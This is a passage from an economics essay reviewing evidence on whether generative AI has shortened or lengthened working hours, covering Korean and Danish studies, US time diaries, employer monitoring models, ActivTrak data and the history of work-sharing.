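*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), by two Bank of Korea economists, reaches a different conclusion about where the time goes. Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Workers reported their total weekly hours at work, their active hours excluding breaks and idle time, and how much time AI had saved or added on each of their main tasks. They also rated their current output on a scale where their output before AI was 100.

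AI reduced active working time by 3.8% among the 37.4% of workers who had used it at work in the previous week. That comes to 1.4% across the whole workforce, the same as the first American figure. About half of the users saved almost nothing, while a small group saved more than 20%. Problem-solving and data analysis took 11.8% less time, and preparing teaching materials took 9.8% less. Ten of the 156 tasks took longer with AI, mostly physical coordination and handling customer complaints. Inexperienced workers saved more time than experienced ones.

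Suh and Oh then checked whether people who saved more time also produced more. The correlation was 0.008, which is almost zero. They concluded that workers use the saved time mainly for leisure on the job, and that productivity statistics therefore understate how much AI benefits people.

Their own figures for leisure only partly fit this. The share of time at work that users spent on breaks and idle time rose by 1.3 percentage points. For a user who is at work for 40 hours, 36 of them active, a saving of 3.8% frees about 82 minutes, but 1.3% of 40 hours is only 31 minutes. Leisure at work would then account for a little under two fifths of the saving. Users may have spent the other 50 minutes or so on tasks the survey did not list, or left work earlier, or they may have misjudged their hours.

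The near-zero correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it does not show whether output rose on average. Suppose AI allows two workers to do 40 hours' work in 36. The first stops four hours early, saving 10% of her time and producing the same amount as before. The second still works 40 hours, saving no time and producing 11% more. Half of their total gain has become output, yet the worker who saved more time produced less. Workers who gain more than these two and split the gain evenly would push the correlation up, so many different mixtures of workers could produce a figure near zero.

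Memory errors also pull the correlation towards zero, and the answers show some signs of confusion. More than a third of users (36.1%) said their output had fallen since they began using AI, whereas people who were merely taking it easier would report unchanged output. Two fifths of those whose output had fallen blamed their unfamiliarity with the tools, which suggests they lost time to learning rather than leisure.

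The best support for the idea that workers take saved time as leisure is that those who saved time reported larger gains in job satisfaction. Workers who saved 10% of their time reported a gain about 0.4 points larger, on a scale from −5 to 5, than those who saved none, even among workers with the same change in output. An easier workday would explain this, but so would a tendency for people who like AI to overrate both their time savings and their satisfaction.

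The Korean and Danish results are more alike than the conclusions drawn from them. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the Danish one, under 10%, is the share of people who took extra breaks, while the Korean one, 1.3 points, measures minutes. But both suggest that workers took some of the saved time as slack and used more than half of it for something else, which in Denmark was mostly other work.

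### National hours since 2022

If American employees had taken the whole 2.2% saving as shorter paid weeks, the average private-sector week would be about 45 minutes shorter than it would otherwise have been. In November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put that week at 34.4 hours, later revised to 34.5. The bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026) put it at 34.4 hours again in 2026. YCharts' *US Total Private Average Weekly Hours* (2026) reproduces the monthly figures, which stayed between 34.1 and 34.7 from March 2022 to April 2026 and were lowest in January 2025. Since then the reported savings from AI have grown by about a third, and the paid week has lengthened slightly.

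Like the Danish registers, this series counts only paid hours. Part-time work and unpaid absence also lower its average, according to FRED's *Average Weekly Hours of All Employees, Total Private* (2026), so a change in who has a job can move it even if nobody's schedule changes. Time diaries include unpaid overtime. The latest diaries are from 2025, and the table's last full year before ChatGPT is 2021.

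| American employees | Before ChatGPT | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Paid hours a week, private sector | 34.4 (November 2022) | 34.4 (November 2026) |
| Paid hours a week, manufacturing | 40.2 (November 2022) | 40.5 (November 2026) |
| Hours worked, on days worked (diaries) | 7.75 (2021) | 7.66 (2025) |
| Hours worked a day, averaged over all days (diaries) | 5.25 (2021) | 5.02 (2025) |
| Share working on an average day (diaries) | 67.8% (2021) | 65.5% (2025) |

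In the diaries, average work time over all seven days fell by 0.23 hours, or about 1.6 hours a week. This is the only official figure that suggests a shorter week, but AI is unlikely to explain much of it. The fall is about 4.4%, twice the total time saving that workers attribute to AI. About three quarters of it came from people working on fewer days, whereas a chatbot that saves a few minutes at a time would be more likely to shorten each workday. The pandemic also distorted work in 2021. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that full-time workers averaged 8.1 hours on the days they worked in both 2024 and 2025, though it did no interviews for six weeks in autumn 2025 because of a government shutdown.

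Hours per person have fallen slightly for a different reason: the share of Americans aged 16 and over with a job fell from 59.6% to 59.3% in the year to November 2026. The unemployment rate also fell, from 4.5% to 4.0%.

AI may still have affected working hours. Paid weeks might have lengthened without it, and a change of 15 or 20 minutes would be too small to distinguish from normal monthly variation. But a general move to shorter weeks on the scale of the reported savings should have been visible by now.

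### Agents

The Danish registers end in December 2024 and the Korean survey dates from mid-2025, so both cover chatbots that answer one request at a time. The American survey runs to 2026, but it still describes generative AI as software that creates text, images, audio or video "in response to prompts". Some workers now use agents, programs that carry out multi-step jobs on their own. Bick and colleagues regard their adoption figures as a lower bound because people may overlook AI that works in the background.

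The answer bands will become a bigger problem as agents spread. A worker whose agent did 20 hours of programming for her last week falls into the same top band as one whose chatbot saved her five hours. If savings are growing fastest among the heaviest users, the series will leave out much of the growth.

Agents may also change what people can do with the time they save. In the Korean survey, a single task accounted for about 70% of the typical user's time savings, and for most people that meant a few minutes a day. Few employees can do much with nine spare minutes except answer some email or get a coffee. An agent that takes over a two-day job frees two days, minus the time spent giving instructions and checking the result. An employer can easily fill that time with another project, but the worker could also take it off.

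### From saved minutes to output, pay or free time

Small time savings are hard to detect in output. The St. Louis Fed economists calculated that the time workers had saved by late 2024 would raise productivity by 1.1% if they had used all of it to produce more. US productivity grew 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024, so an extra 1.1% spread over two years would be hard to distinguish from a good year. *Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on later research at the same bank that used AI to search about 490,000 earnings calls between executives and investors. About 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity described gains that executives still expected.

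Serdar Ozkan, an economist who worked on that research, compares AI with electricity, which took several decades to raise productivity because factories first had to change their layouts and retrain their staff. Offices have similar obstacles. A lawyer may draft a contract in half the time, but the two sides still have to find a time when everyone can meet. Until firms change the slow steps, the lawyer spends the saved time on other tasks and the contract is signed no sooner.

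Employers also have to reorganize work before they can use time savings that are spread across many employees. If ten people each save two hours a week, they save 20 hours in total, or half a full-time job. By rearranging the work, a manager can use that time to take on an extra client, leave a vacancy unfilled or close the office early on Fridays.

Ozkan also suggests that falling prices can hide a productivity gain from the statistics. If anyone can produce a decent marketing brochure in a minute, brochures become cheap, and a firm that makes ten times as many may earn no more from them. Customers then get the benefit. Workers' pay would buy more without rising, so studies that compare the earnings of AI users and non-users would not detect the gain.

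Pay is more likely to rise once employers can tell which of their staff work well with AI and have to compete for them. The Danish job changers may be an early case. But the pay advantage lasts only while the skill is scarce, and chatbots are easy to learn. If almost everybody in an occupation can use them equally well, no firm needs to pay extra for the skill.

Employees can take saved minutes as slack without asking anyone, but they need their employer's agreement to turn them into a shorter day or a longer holiday. A saving of 52 minutes a week adds up to about 40 hours over a working year of 46 weeks. If the workers' estimates are right, American employers could on average give everybody an extra week of holiday and still get as much done as they would without AI. They would have to give up whatever their staff now do with those 52 minutes. They would also have to decide whether to give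 the week to everybody or only to workers such as programmers, because cleaners have saved almost nothing.

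## Why some workers who use AI work longer

Danish payroll records and American official statistics suggest that AI has barely changed the length of the working week. Some other studies have found longer days among people who use AI, or whose jobs it could affect. In the most detailed of these, *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) linked twenty years of time diaries to AI patents and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI work longer and have less leisure. They explain this with a model of how employers pay workers whose effort they cannot see.

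### Paying for effort nobody can see

The model adapts one that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1987. Suppose an agency can count what a saleswoman sells but cannot tell how hard she tried. Her weekly output is

output = γ × a + luck,

where a is her effort, which Jiang and colleagues treat as her working hours, and γ (gamma) is what one more hour adds. The agency pays her a fixed sum plus a share, β (beta), of her output, so an extra hour earns her β × γ. Each hour is also more tiresome than the last, and the model sets the burden of one more hour at k × a. She keeps working until the two are equal, which gives

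a = β × γ / k.

A bigger share makes her work longer. It also means that luck moves her pay more, and the agency has to raise the fixed sum to make up for the risk. The share that suits the agency best is

β = γ² / (γ² + k × r × v),

where v measures how much luck varies and r how strongly she dislikes risk. (Jiang and colleagues leave γ out of this formula, which is right only when γ is 1, but every effect has the same direction either way.)

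Suppose each hour of a worker's time adds £20 to output, she keeps half of that £20, and she works 40 hours. The numbers are invented, so only the direction of the changes in the table matters.

| What AI does | Her share of output | Her week |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 40 hours |
| Makes an hour add 5% more to output | 52% | 44 hours |
| Makes luck vary a fifth less | 56% | 44 hours |
| Both of these | 58% | 49 hours |
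| Makes an hour add 5% less to output | 47% | 36 hours |

AI can help an agency separate a worker's effort from luck. Software that records her calls and compares them with her colleagues' can show whether a bad month was her fault. The agency can then safely tie more of her pay to results, so she works longer. But if AI takes over the skilled part of her job, each hour she works adds less, and she works fewer hours.

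In this version of the model, a better job offer from elsewhere leads the agency to raise the fixed sum to keep her, but it does not change her hours, because the model assumes that people don't want more free time as they get richer. To let bargaining affect hours, Jiang and colleagues instead assume that richer people do want more free time. A worker who can claim much of the gain from AI then takes some of it as shorter hours, at least under certain assumptions, such as that people get more enjoyment from spending when they have more time off. A worker who cannot claim the gain has a stronger reason to work and no extra income to make her want more time off.

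The weakest step in the argument is treating effort as hours. Employers can usually see how long someone is at work, and an employer who can measure results exactly might let a worker leave early. The same kind of theory can also predict less effort. If AI makes passable work much easier but excellent work only slightly easier, workers will be more tempted to coast, and the employer may accept that rather than pay more for full effort.

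### Diaries and patents

Jiang and colleagues used 124,385 diaries from the American Time Use Survey, collected from people aged 16 to 65 between 2004 and 2023. They excluded the technology sector because they wanted to study workers who use AI rather than those who invent it. Each diary covers one day, which they multiply by seven to estimate weekly hours.

The exposure scores are based on about 9,000 of the most heavily cited AI patents since 2000. A GPT model compared each patent with the official task lists of about 950 occupations and rated the overlap from 1 to 10. An occupation's score is the sum of its ratings over five years of patents, converted to a rank from 1 to 100. Management analysts and computer systems managers rank near the top, and barbers, dancers and meat packers near the bottom.

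People in an occupation at the 75th percentile of this ranking worked 2.25 hours a week more than similar people in an occupation at the 25th. Management analysts may have worked longer than barbers for reasons unrelated to AI, so the economists also compared each occupation with itself over time. This reduced the difference to 1.15 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.0.

The estimate of 1.15 extra hours a week is for an occupation that climbs fifty places, which few do. A climb of ten places goes with about 14 extra minutes a week. Because the score is a ranking, one occupation can rise only if others fall, so we can't tell from the estimate whether progress in AI lengthened the average week.

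To estimate the effect of ChatGPT, Jiang and colleagues used a different score, which measures how many of an occupation's tasks people could do better with the chatbot. From 2022 to 2023, weekly working time rose by 3.75 hours more in occupations at the 75th percentile of this score than in those at the 25th, and weekly leisure fell by 3.85 hours more. The working-time estimate is based on 8,148 diaries and has a confidence interval of about 0.9 to 6.6 hours.

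In the twenty-year data, workers who lost leisure spent less time on relaxing, meals and sleep beyond the basic minimum, while their screen time hardly changed. Working hours rose more for women than for men, and more for younger workers than for older ones.

### Is 3.75 hours believable?

The twenty-year result holds up in many checks. Replacing the GPT ratings with an older text-matching method raises the within-occupation estimate to 2.45 hours. Excluding weekend diaries, unemployed people or workers who were away from work on the diary day gives estimates between 1.0 and 1.4 hours. Among hourly paid workers, the estimate is 1.65 hours. Jiang and colleagues also found no link between exposure and the number of people an occupation employs, so the extra hours probably don't come from staff covering for dismissed colleagues.

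The ChatGPT result is much less secure. It compares only two years, so there is no earlier trend to check. The estimate also changes a lot with the choice of sample. When the economists split workers by how well AI complements their jobs, the estimate was 8.9 hours for one group and 4.5 for the other, both above the 3.75 for all workers together. This can happen because each group gets its own statistical adjustments, but it is still a reason for caution.

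Workers in occupations exposed to AI also don't necessarily use it. Even in late 2024, only 27% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in a given week. Suppose that in 2023 the share of workers using it was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation than in the less exposed one. If those additional users accounted for the whole effect, each would have had to work 12.5 hours a week longer to raise the average by 3.75 hours. People can respond to AI without using it, for instance by working more now because they fear lower pay later, but a response that large within a year would be extraordinary.

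National figures support the same conclusion. If ChatGPT did not change the least exposed workers' hours, the estimate implies that the average working week grew by nearly four hours in a year. Neither the paid week nor the diary average has grown by close to that much. For the estimate to fit these figures, less exposed workers would have had to cut their hours about as much as more exposed workers lengthened theirs.

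Remote work is a more likely cause of at least part of the gap. Chatbots help most with office jobs, which are also the jobs people can do at home. Pabilonia and Vernon found that remote workers' hours had nearly caught up with those of on-site workers by 2023–24. The ChatGPT comparison adjusts for trends in each state and industry but not for changes in who works at home.

An occupation's average week can also grow without anybody in it working longer, if the mix of workers and positions changes. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compares occupations whose AI exposure rose by different amounts over three years. Where it rose by one standard deviation more, the average week lengthened by 12 minutes and the share of part-timers fell by 0.74 percentage points. The study attributes the longer average to such a change. Jiang and colleagues adjust for age, education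 and family, but they cannot rule out this explanation for their own findings, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects the diaries they use from different people every year.

### Software that watches

Employers bought a lot of monitoring software when their staff went home in 2020. Some of it logs which programs people use and when, and newer versions use AI to rate the work or suggest what to do next. Jiang and colleagues used this surge in purchases to test their monitoring explanation. They had a GPT model score 65 occupations that people could do from home before the pandemic on how much AI could help employers direct, evaluate and discipline workers.

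After 2020, employees in occupations at the 75th percentile of this score worked 2.2 more hours a week, relative to those at the 25th, than in the previous five years. Tools for directing and evaluating workers account for this result. The estimate for tools that discipline workers was smaller and could be zero, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from the other two. The self-employed, who have no employer to watch them, showed no such pattern. This fits the theory, but the diaries include far fewer self-employed people, so a real effect would be harder to detect.

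The economists also examined employee reviews on the website Glassdoor. In the more exposed of two occupations, about 9% more reviews complained of surveillance, but complaints about the risk of losing a job were no more common. Overall satisfaction was only 0.026 points lower on a five-point scale.

The monitoring score measures what software could do in a job, and the diaries don't identify employers, so it is unclear which of these workers were monitored by software. The pandemic also changed remote jobs in many other ways. A better test would follow firms that installed monitoring software at different times.

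### Who can claim the gain

Jiang and colleagues expect AI to lengthen hours less where workers are in a strong position. To test this, they measured workers' power over employers by whether many firms employ people in the occupation and by the number of vacancies per existing job. They also used two measures of firms' power over customers, because a firm with few rivals has more profit to share with its workers. The table shows the change in weekly hours associated with a fifty-place rise in exposure, which is measured as patents that help workers minus patents that replace them.

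| Measure | Weaker position | Stronger position |
|---|---|---|
| Many firms employ people in the occupation | +1.55 hours | +0.80 hours |
| Many vacancies for each existing job | +2.05 hours | −0.85 hours |
| Firms' products differ from their rivals' | +1.25 hours | +0.65 hours |
| A few firms make most of the industry's sales | +1.40 hours | −0.15 hours |

(The abstract describes the longer days as typical of "competitive" labour markets, which is confusing. It means markets where workers compete for employers, since hours rose least where employers competed for workers.)

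Where employers struggled to fill jobs, greater exposure to AI went with slightly shorter working weeks. This suggests that whether AI lengthens or shortens hours depends on who has bargaining power. But the contrasts by number of employers and by product are statistically weak, and occupations with many vacancies differ from others in more than bargaining power. Workers also got some of the gain everywhere, since a fifty-place rise in an occupation's exposure ranking went with about 2.3% higher hourly pay.

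### Eight months in a technology company

Exposure statistics contain little detail about what a longer or busier day looks like. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the Haas School of Business at Berkeley, studied this inside an American technology company with about 200 employees. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they observed the company two days a week from April to December 2025 and interviewed more than 40 people in engineering, product, design and other departments. ITPro reports that the company offered everyone subscriptions to AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them.

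Ye told Laura Counts, who writes for the school, that people began doing work that used to belong to someone else or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings, or in the evening when an idea came to them. They also worked on several tasks at once, running an AI program in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting, and some ran several agents together.

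Workers who use AI can end up working longer without being told to. Starting a report used to take a free hour, but writing a prompt takes half a minute, so people can do it while queuing for lunch. If the AI then needs ten minutes to finish, the worker is likely to start another task while waiting. These habits don't necessarily lengthen the day by much. Working through lunch adds half an hour, while doing three things at once between nine and five makes the worker more tired without adding any hours.

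Employees enjoyed prompting and experimenting and talked about momentum, but when they looked back on their work as a whole, some felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye expects a cycle in which more output raises expectations and what was once extra effort becomes the norm. The BlackBerry users Mazmanian and colleagues interviewed had a similar experience. Ranganathan and Ye recommend that firms plan pauses, collect AI output into batches and protect time for uninterrupted work.

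The study had no comparison group, so staff at a small technology company in 2025 might have been taking on more work even without AI. Its account of work before AI relies on employees' memories, and the researchers did not measure hours. They convincingly describe how AI can fill up a day, but in a company whose employees probably liked new tools more than most.

### ActivTrak's ninety minutes

The figure newspapers repeat most comes from ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026). According to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026), ActivTrak analysed 9,140 office workers at 467 firms between April and September 2026. The average working day was 8.4 to 9.1 hours for AI users, depending on how much they used AI, and 7.6 hours for non-users. ActivTrak sells software that employers use to monitor staff and measure the effects of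 AI, so it benefits when managers worry about their staff or about AI.

These are spans, not hours of active work. The comparison is also between different people, not the same people before and after they started using AI. As Tech Times UK points out, people with long days may be more likely to adopt AI. A part-time bookkeeper who logs on for four hours has little time to try a chatbot, while a manager with a ten-hour day has many chances to use one.

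ActivTrak's figures for work outside scheduled hours give another reason to doubt that AI lengthens the day. Heavy users, who spend more than 45 minutes a day in AI tools, did 18 minutes more of this work than non-users. It made up 32.3% of heavy users' day and 31.9% of non-users'. If those are shares of the span, heavy users' day comes to about 8.4 hours, the bottom of the range for AI users. The extra ninety minutes would then be in the days of people who use AI less.

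Other ActivTrak data support this suspicion. A few months earlier, *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026) reported on 120,620 ActivTrak users and concluded that deep use of AI goes with shorter days. The most intensive AI users, only 2% of the workforce, had a workday span of 6 hours 46 minutes, against 7 hours 5 minutes for moderate users. The company's two analyses, made within months of each other, led to opposite headlines, which suggests that the result depends heavily on who is in the sample and how the company sorts them.

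ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) tracked 10,584 users for 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Their time in every category of software rose, by between 27% and 346%, and their time on email doubled. Even a 27% increase would add about an hour and three quarters to a productive day of six and a half hours. Yet the same report found that productive time across all employees, 80% of whom used AI, had risen by only 19 minutes, and that the average working day had shrunk by 2%. People may often start using AI when they begin a new job or project, which would raise all their activity at once.

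*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) makes a more careful before-and-after comparison, using the times at which software developers at one company submitted or reviewed code. After they adopted AI, the time between their first and last submission or review of the day grew by about 40 minutes, and the share of this activity at unusual hours rose from 7% to 11%. According to the paper, these figures overstate any change in working hours. A developer who submits code twice as often leaves twice as many time stamps, so the first will tend to come earlier and the last later even if she works the same hours.

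### Hours at the AI companies

People who build AI work some of the longest weeks. In October 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that leading researchers and executives at the big AI laboratories regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. WIRED had reported that summer that OpenAI would largely close for a week so that its staff, many of whom had been working about 80 hours a week, could recover. In a memo that The New York Times obtained in February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on the Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the most productive amount and that the final race to AI with human-level general abilities had begun.

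When laboratories compete to be first, the value of an extra hour of work depends on how many hours their rivals work. If every laboratory cut its week to 40 hours, none would lose its place, but a laboratory that did so alone might. Employees who hold shares in their company also have a great deal to gain from its being early. And anyone who thinks the next two or three years will matter more than the rest of their career has a reason to work longer hours now and rest later.

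The bargaining part of Jiang and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit these researchers, because rival firms compete fiercely to hire them and they could demand shorter hours if they wanted them. Their long weeks show that competition and large rewards can lengthen hours, but are weak evidence on whether AI lengthens the day of an accountant who uses it. Programmers at start-ups worked long hours well before they had AI. People also tend to overstate very long weeks when they report them from memory, so the true figures are probably lower, though still far above forty hours.

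### Which results conflict

Surveys of time savings seem to contradict this. For *AI and Time at Work* (2026), Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults in summer 2026. A third of the workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, and 9% said it saved them eight hours or more. Those 9% accounted for over half of the hours saved. In Korea, Suh and Oh found the largest savings in occupations with high exposure to language models, the kind in which Jiang and colleagues found longer weeks.

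| Study | Measure | Period | Comparison | Result | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, ChatGPT | Diaries | 2022–2023 | More and less exposed occupations | +3.75 hours a week | Too high: remote work and changing staff |
| Jiang and colleagues, long run | Diaries | 2004–2023 | Each occupation over time | +1.15 hours a week | Probably too high: changing staff |
| *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* | Average weekly hours | Three years | Larger and smaller rises in exposure | +0.2 hours a week | Reflects who holds the jobs |
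| Ranganathan and Ye | Observation, interviews | 2025 | None | Fuller, longer days | Memory, one keen company |
| ActivTrak, October | Span of the day | 2026 | Users and non-users | +0.8 to 1.5 hours a day | Too high: busy people adopt AI |
| *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* | Time stamps on code | To 2026 | Same developers, before and after | +40 minutes of span a day | Too high: more code, more stamps |
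| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish payroll hours | 2022–2024 | Users and non-users | No change, within 2% | Misses unpaid overtime |
| Suh and Oh | Recalled time on tasks | 2025 | Workers' estimates without AI | Users' active time 3.8% lower | Memory |
| Bick and colleagues | Recalled time savings | 2024–2026 | Same work without AI | 2.2% of all hours saved | Not a change in hours |
| Lazer and colleagues | Recalled time savings | 2026 | Same work without AI | A third save an hour or more a week | Not a change in hours |

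AI can save people time and still lengthen their weeks if they take on new work that takes longer than the time AI saves. The working day can also spread over a longer span without total hours rising. Korean workers in a national sample took slightly more breaks after adopting AI, while the staff Ranganathan and Ye observed at a small technology company gave theirs up, but the two groups may simply behave differently.

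Jiang and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT added 3.75 hours in 2023, about five times the largest average change consistent with the Danish payroll records. Unpaid overtime could explain some of the gap, since payrolls miss it. But in the American diaries, the long-run effect was no smaller among hourly paid workers, whose extra hours would normally appear on a payroll. The gap may also exist partly because Danish workers bargain better. The Danish study is the stronger evidence because it records who used chatbots and follows the same people for two years, so something other than AI probably accounts for most of the 3.75 hours.

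The American studies of occupations also disagree about how much hours have increased, and the smaller figure, 12 minutes a week, is easier to believe. It is too small to show up in national statistics, and it is consistent with much longer days in some jobs and shorter ones in others. The people most likely to be working longer are those who choose their own tasks, receive no overtime pay and have few other possible employers. Time diaries kept by these workers before and after they started using AI would show whether their hours rose.

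## Shorter weeks or fewer jobs

AI may eventually reduce the total amount of paid work, and employers could then shorten everyone's week or employ fewer people. In Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok points out that a 40% unemployment rate sounds catastrophic and a three-day week sounds wonderful, though both remove the same amount of labour.

Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week, and AI cuts the work available from 4,000 hours to 2,400. Employers can keep 60 people on 40 hours and dismiss the other 40, or keep all 100 on 24 hours, which is three eight-hour days. Either way, average hours across the 100 people fall from 40 to 24, and at $20 an hour the weekly wage bill is $48,000. If employers cut jobs, 60 people earn $800 a week and 40 earn nothing, while with a three-day week everyone earns $480. People who like the idea of a three-day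 week presumably imagine it with five days' pay, which would require hourly pay to rise by two thirds.

*Microfoundations and Macro Implications of Indivisible Labor* gives a formal version of Tabarrok's point. It shows that if an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, figures for total hours and earnings are not enough to determine whether everyone works a little less or some people stop working. This condition roughly holds for a couple who pool their income, but not for a dismissed clerk and a colleague who was kept on.

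Tabarrok also points out that American working hours fell by about 40% between 1870 and today, from nearly 3,000 a year to about 1,800, without a matching rise in unemployment. This is good evidence that an economy can absorb a very large reduction in work, but the American reduction took a century and a half, with hours falling by about a third of a percent a year. If AI removed 40% of all work in ten years, the average week would have to shrink by 5% a year to keep everybody in a job, five times as fast as in France and Germany after the war. Tabarrok expects a slower transition than the pessimists do. He also thinks governments have more control over how people share the work than over how much of it AI does, and suggests that they declare an "AI dividend" and create more holidays.

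### Why employers prefer fewer people

Some of the cost of an employee doesn't depend on her hours. An American employer may pay for her health insurance, and any employer has to recruit, train, equip and manage her. Suppose these costs are $380 a week per person, on top of wages of $20 an hour. The 2,400 hours would then cost $70,800 a week with 60 full-time employees and $86,000 with 100 people on three-day weeks, or 21% more. With fixed costs of only $50 a week per person, the gap would be 4%.

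Lars Calmfors and Michael Hoel showed in 1988 that, because of fixed costs, shortening the standard week (the hours worked before overtime rates begin) can reduce employment. Batut, Garnero and Tondini (2022) summarise the argument in *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions*. For example, if a new employee earns $20 an hour and adds $380 a week in fixed costs, a 40-hour standard week costs the employer $1,180, or $29.50 an hour. Overtime at time and a half costs $30 an hour, so an employer with extra work will hire. If the government cuts the standard week to 35 hours and hourly pay stays the same, a new employee costs $30.86 an hour. Overtime still costs $30, so the employer now asks existing staff to work longer instead.

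An employer pays to hire and train each worker only once. If she expects a slump to end, she has a reason to keep trained people on short weeks instead of laying them off and replacing them later. American factories did this on a large scale in the Great Depression, although around a quarter of the labour force was unemployed at the worst point. An employer who thinks AI has removed the work for good has less reason to keep trained workers.

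Larger teams are also harder to coordinate. Six people form 15 pairs who may need to talk to each other, while ten people form 45. And in some jobs an hour of work is worth more as part of a long week than a short one, because clients want the lawyer who knows their case to be available all week. If a lawyer who works half the hours earns less than half the pay, she may prefer to risk losing her job rather than accept a definite cut in hours.

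Krusell and colleagues, as described earlier, expect the share of people who work to shrink because jobs come in large blocks of hours. Boppart, Krusell and Olsson, in *Who should work how much?*, add a reason why this has not happened faster. An economy would produce more if its most productive people worked the longest hours, yet people on high and low wages work almost the same amount. They attribute much of this to how well households can insure themselves. Someone on a low wage with no savings and little state support cannot afford to stop working, even if her work produces little.

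It seems to follow that with generous income support, a larger share of any fall in work would come from fewer people working rather than from shorter weeks. Recent American history fits this. Hours per person have declined since the early 2000s, and Birinci and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to government benefits for people without jobs, above all Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Medicaid covered roughly 20 million Americans in the early 1970s and almost 100 million in the early 2020s. This result comes from a model, so it depends on how well the model captures what people would have done without the benefits.

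Job losses also get more attention than shorter hours. Bick, Blandin and Fuchs-Schündeln note in *Reassessing Economic Constraints* that central banks usually judge the labour market by how many people have work and focus less on how long they work. A government that watches the unemployment rate would notice 40 dismissals at once, but might take years to notice that 100 people were working shorter weeks.

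### How the forty-hour week came about

Hundreds of thousands of Americans went on strike for the eight-hour day in May 1886. Part of the case for shorter hours was always that they would create jobs. The union leader Samuel Gompers, quoted in a CEPR column, held that "the hours of work are too long" as long as one man was looking for work and could not find it. Economists use the term work-sharing for cutting each person's hours so that the same work employs more people.

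Some employers shortened hours voluntarily. *How AI can support the four-day work week* (Warwick, 2025) mentions the best-known case, Henry Ford, who adopted an eight-hour day and a two-day weekend in 1926 after finding that shorter hours improved productivity. In 1933 the US Senate passed a bill for a thirty-hour week to spread the available work among more people, but it never became law. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 made long weeks more expensive without forbidding them. It required many employers to pay time and a half for hours beyond 44 a week, and lowered the threshold to 40 by 1940.

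It is hard to say how much of the decline came from higher pay, from unions and from law. The most careful estimate covers only 1909 to 1919, when the eight-hour day became normal in American factories. Whaples attributes about half of the drop in hours in that decade to rising wages in the wartime boom, about a fifth to the fall in immigration, which left employers with fewer people willing to work very long hours, and about a seventh to unions. Electrification and government policy account for some of the rest.

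This fits poorly with the view of Andreescu and colleagues that unions and legislators were mainly responsible for shorter hours. Some of the disagreement may be about words, because wages rise fastest when workers are scarce, which is also when unions win strikes. An economist who credits the boom and a historian who credits the strike may be describing the same event. Factory weeks were already well below forty hours in the Depression, before the 1938 law passed, and they rose above forty in the war despite it. I suspect the law did more to keep the week at forty afterwards than to bring it there.

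### Why Europeans came to work less than Americans

Americans and Europeans worked about the same hours in the early 1970s, but by the mid-1990s Americans worked far more. The table shows hours per person aged 15 to 64, using data from Birinci and colleagues, with the American figure set to 100 in each decade.

| Country | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 95 | 72 | 77 |
| Germany | 127 | 76 | 83 |
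| Netherlands | 75 | 72 | 86 |
| United Kingdom | 102 | 91 | 99 |
| Average of 20 rich countries | 99 | 85 | 92 |

The economist Edward Prescott argued in 2004 that taxes explain the gap. He estimated that by the mid-1990s, taxes on work and spending took about 60% of the earnings from an extra hour of work in France and Germany, and about 40% in the United States. A French worker who took an hour off therefore gave up much less than an American.

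Taxes could explain the whole gap in working hours only if people responded to them very strongly. Birinci and colleagues estimate that a 1% rise in pay lengthens a typical worker's hours by 0.06% and raises employment by 0.32%. These estimates imply that if people kept 40% of their earnings from an extra hour instead of 60%, hours per person would fall by about 14%, roughly half of the gap with France or Germany in the 1990s. This crude calculation suggests that taxes explain only part of the gap.

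Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote offered a rival explanation in *Work and Leisure in the U.S. and Europe* (2005), attributing Europe's shorter hours to unions and labour regulation. European unions in declining industries had campaigned under the slogan "work less, work all". Much of the difference was in holidays, since the average American worked about 46 weeks a year and the average French worker 40. They also thought that people value time off more when friends and family have it too, so a holiday that a union wins for its members makes other people want one. Gethin and Saez's data favour this explanation, because the link between high taxes and short hours disappears once they allow for regulation.

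Evidence from the period when Europe cut its hours gives little support to the slogan that shorter hours mean more jobs. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, hours per person in the average rich country fell by about 16% relative to the United States. About half of this came from shorter hours per worker and half from lower employment rates. In 14 of the 20 countries, both fell relative to the United States. The Netherlands came closest to sharing work. Its hours per worker fell by about 13% relative to the United States, while its employment rate rose by about 8%.

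The gap has halved since the 1990s, entirely because of employment. The average country's employment rate rose by about 11% relative to America's, while its hours per worker fell by a further 2%. European countries therefore ended up with short weeks and many jobs, but the jobs came decades after most of the fall in weekly hours. Birinci and colleagues find that changes in tax rates had little effect outside Sweden in this later period, which isn't evidence for or against their effect in the earlier period Prescott studied.

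### When governments cut hours to create jobs

Comparisons between countries cannot isolate the effect of a shorter week. Several governments and unions have cut hours partly to raise employment, and economists have compared the affected workers and firms with unaffected ones.

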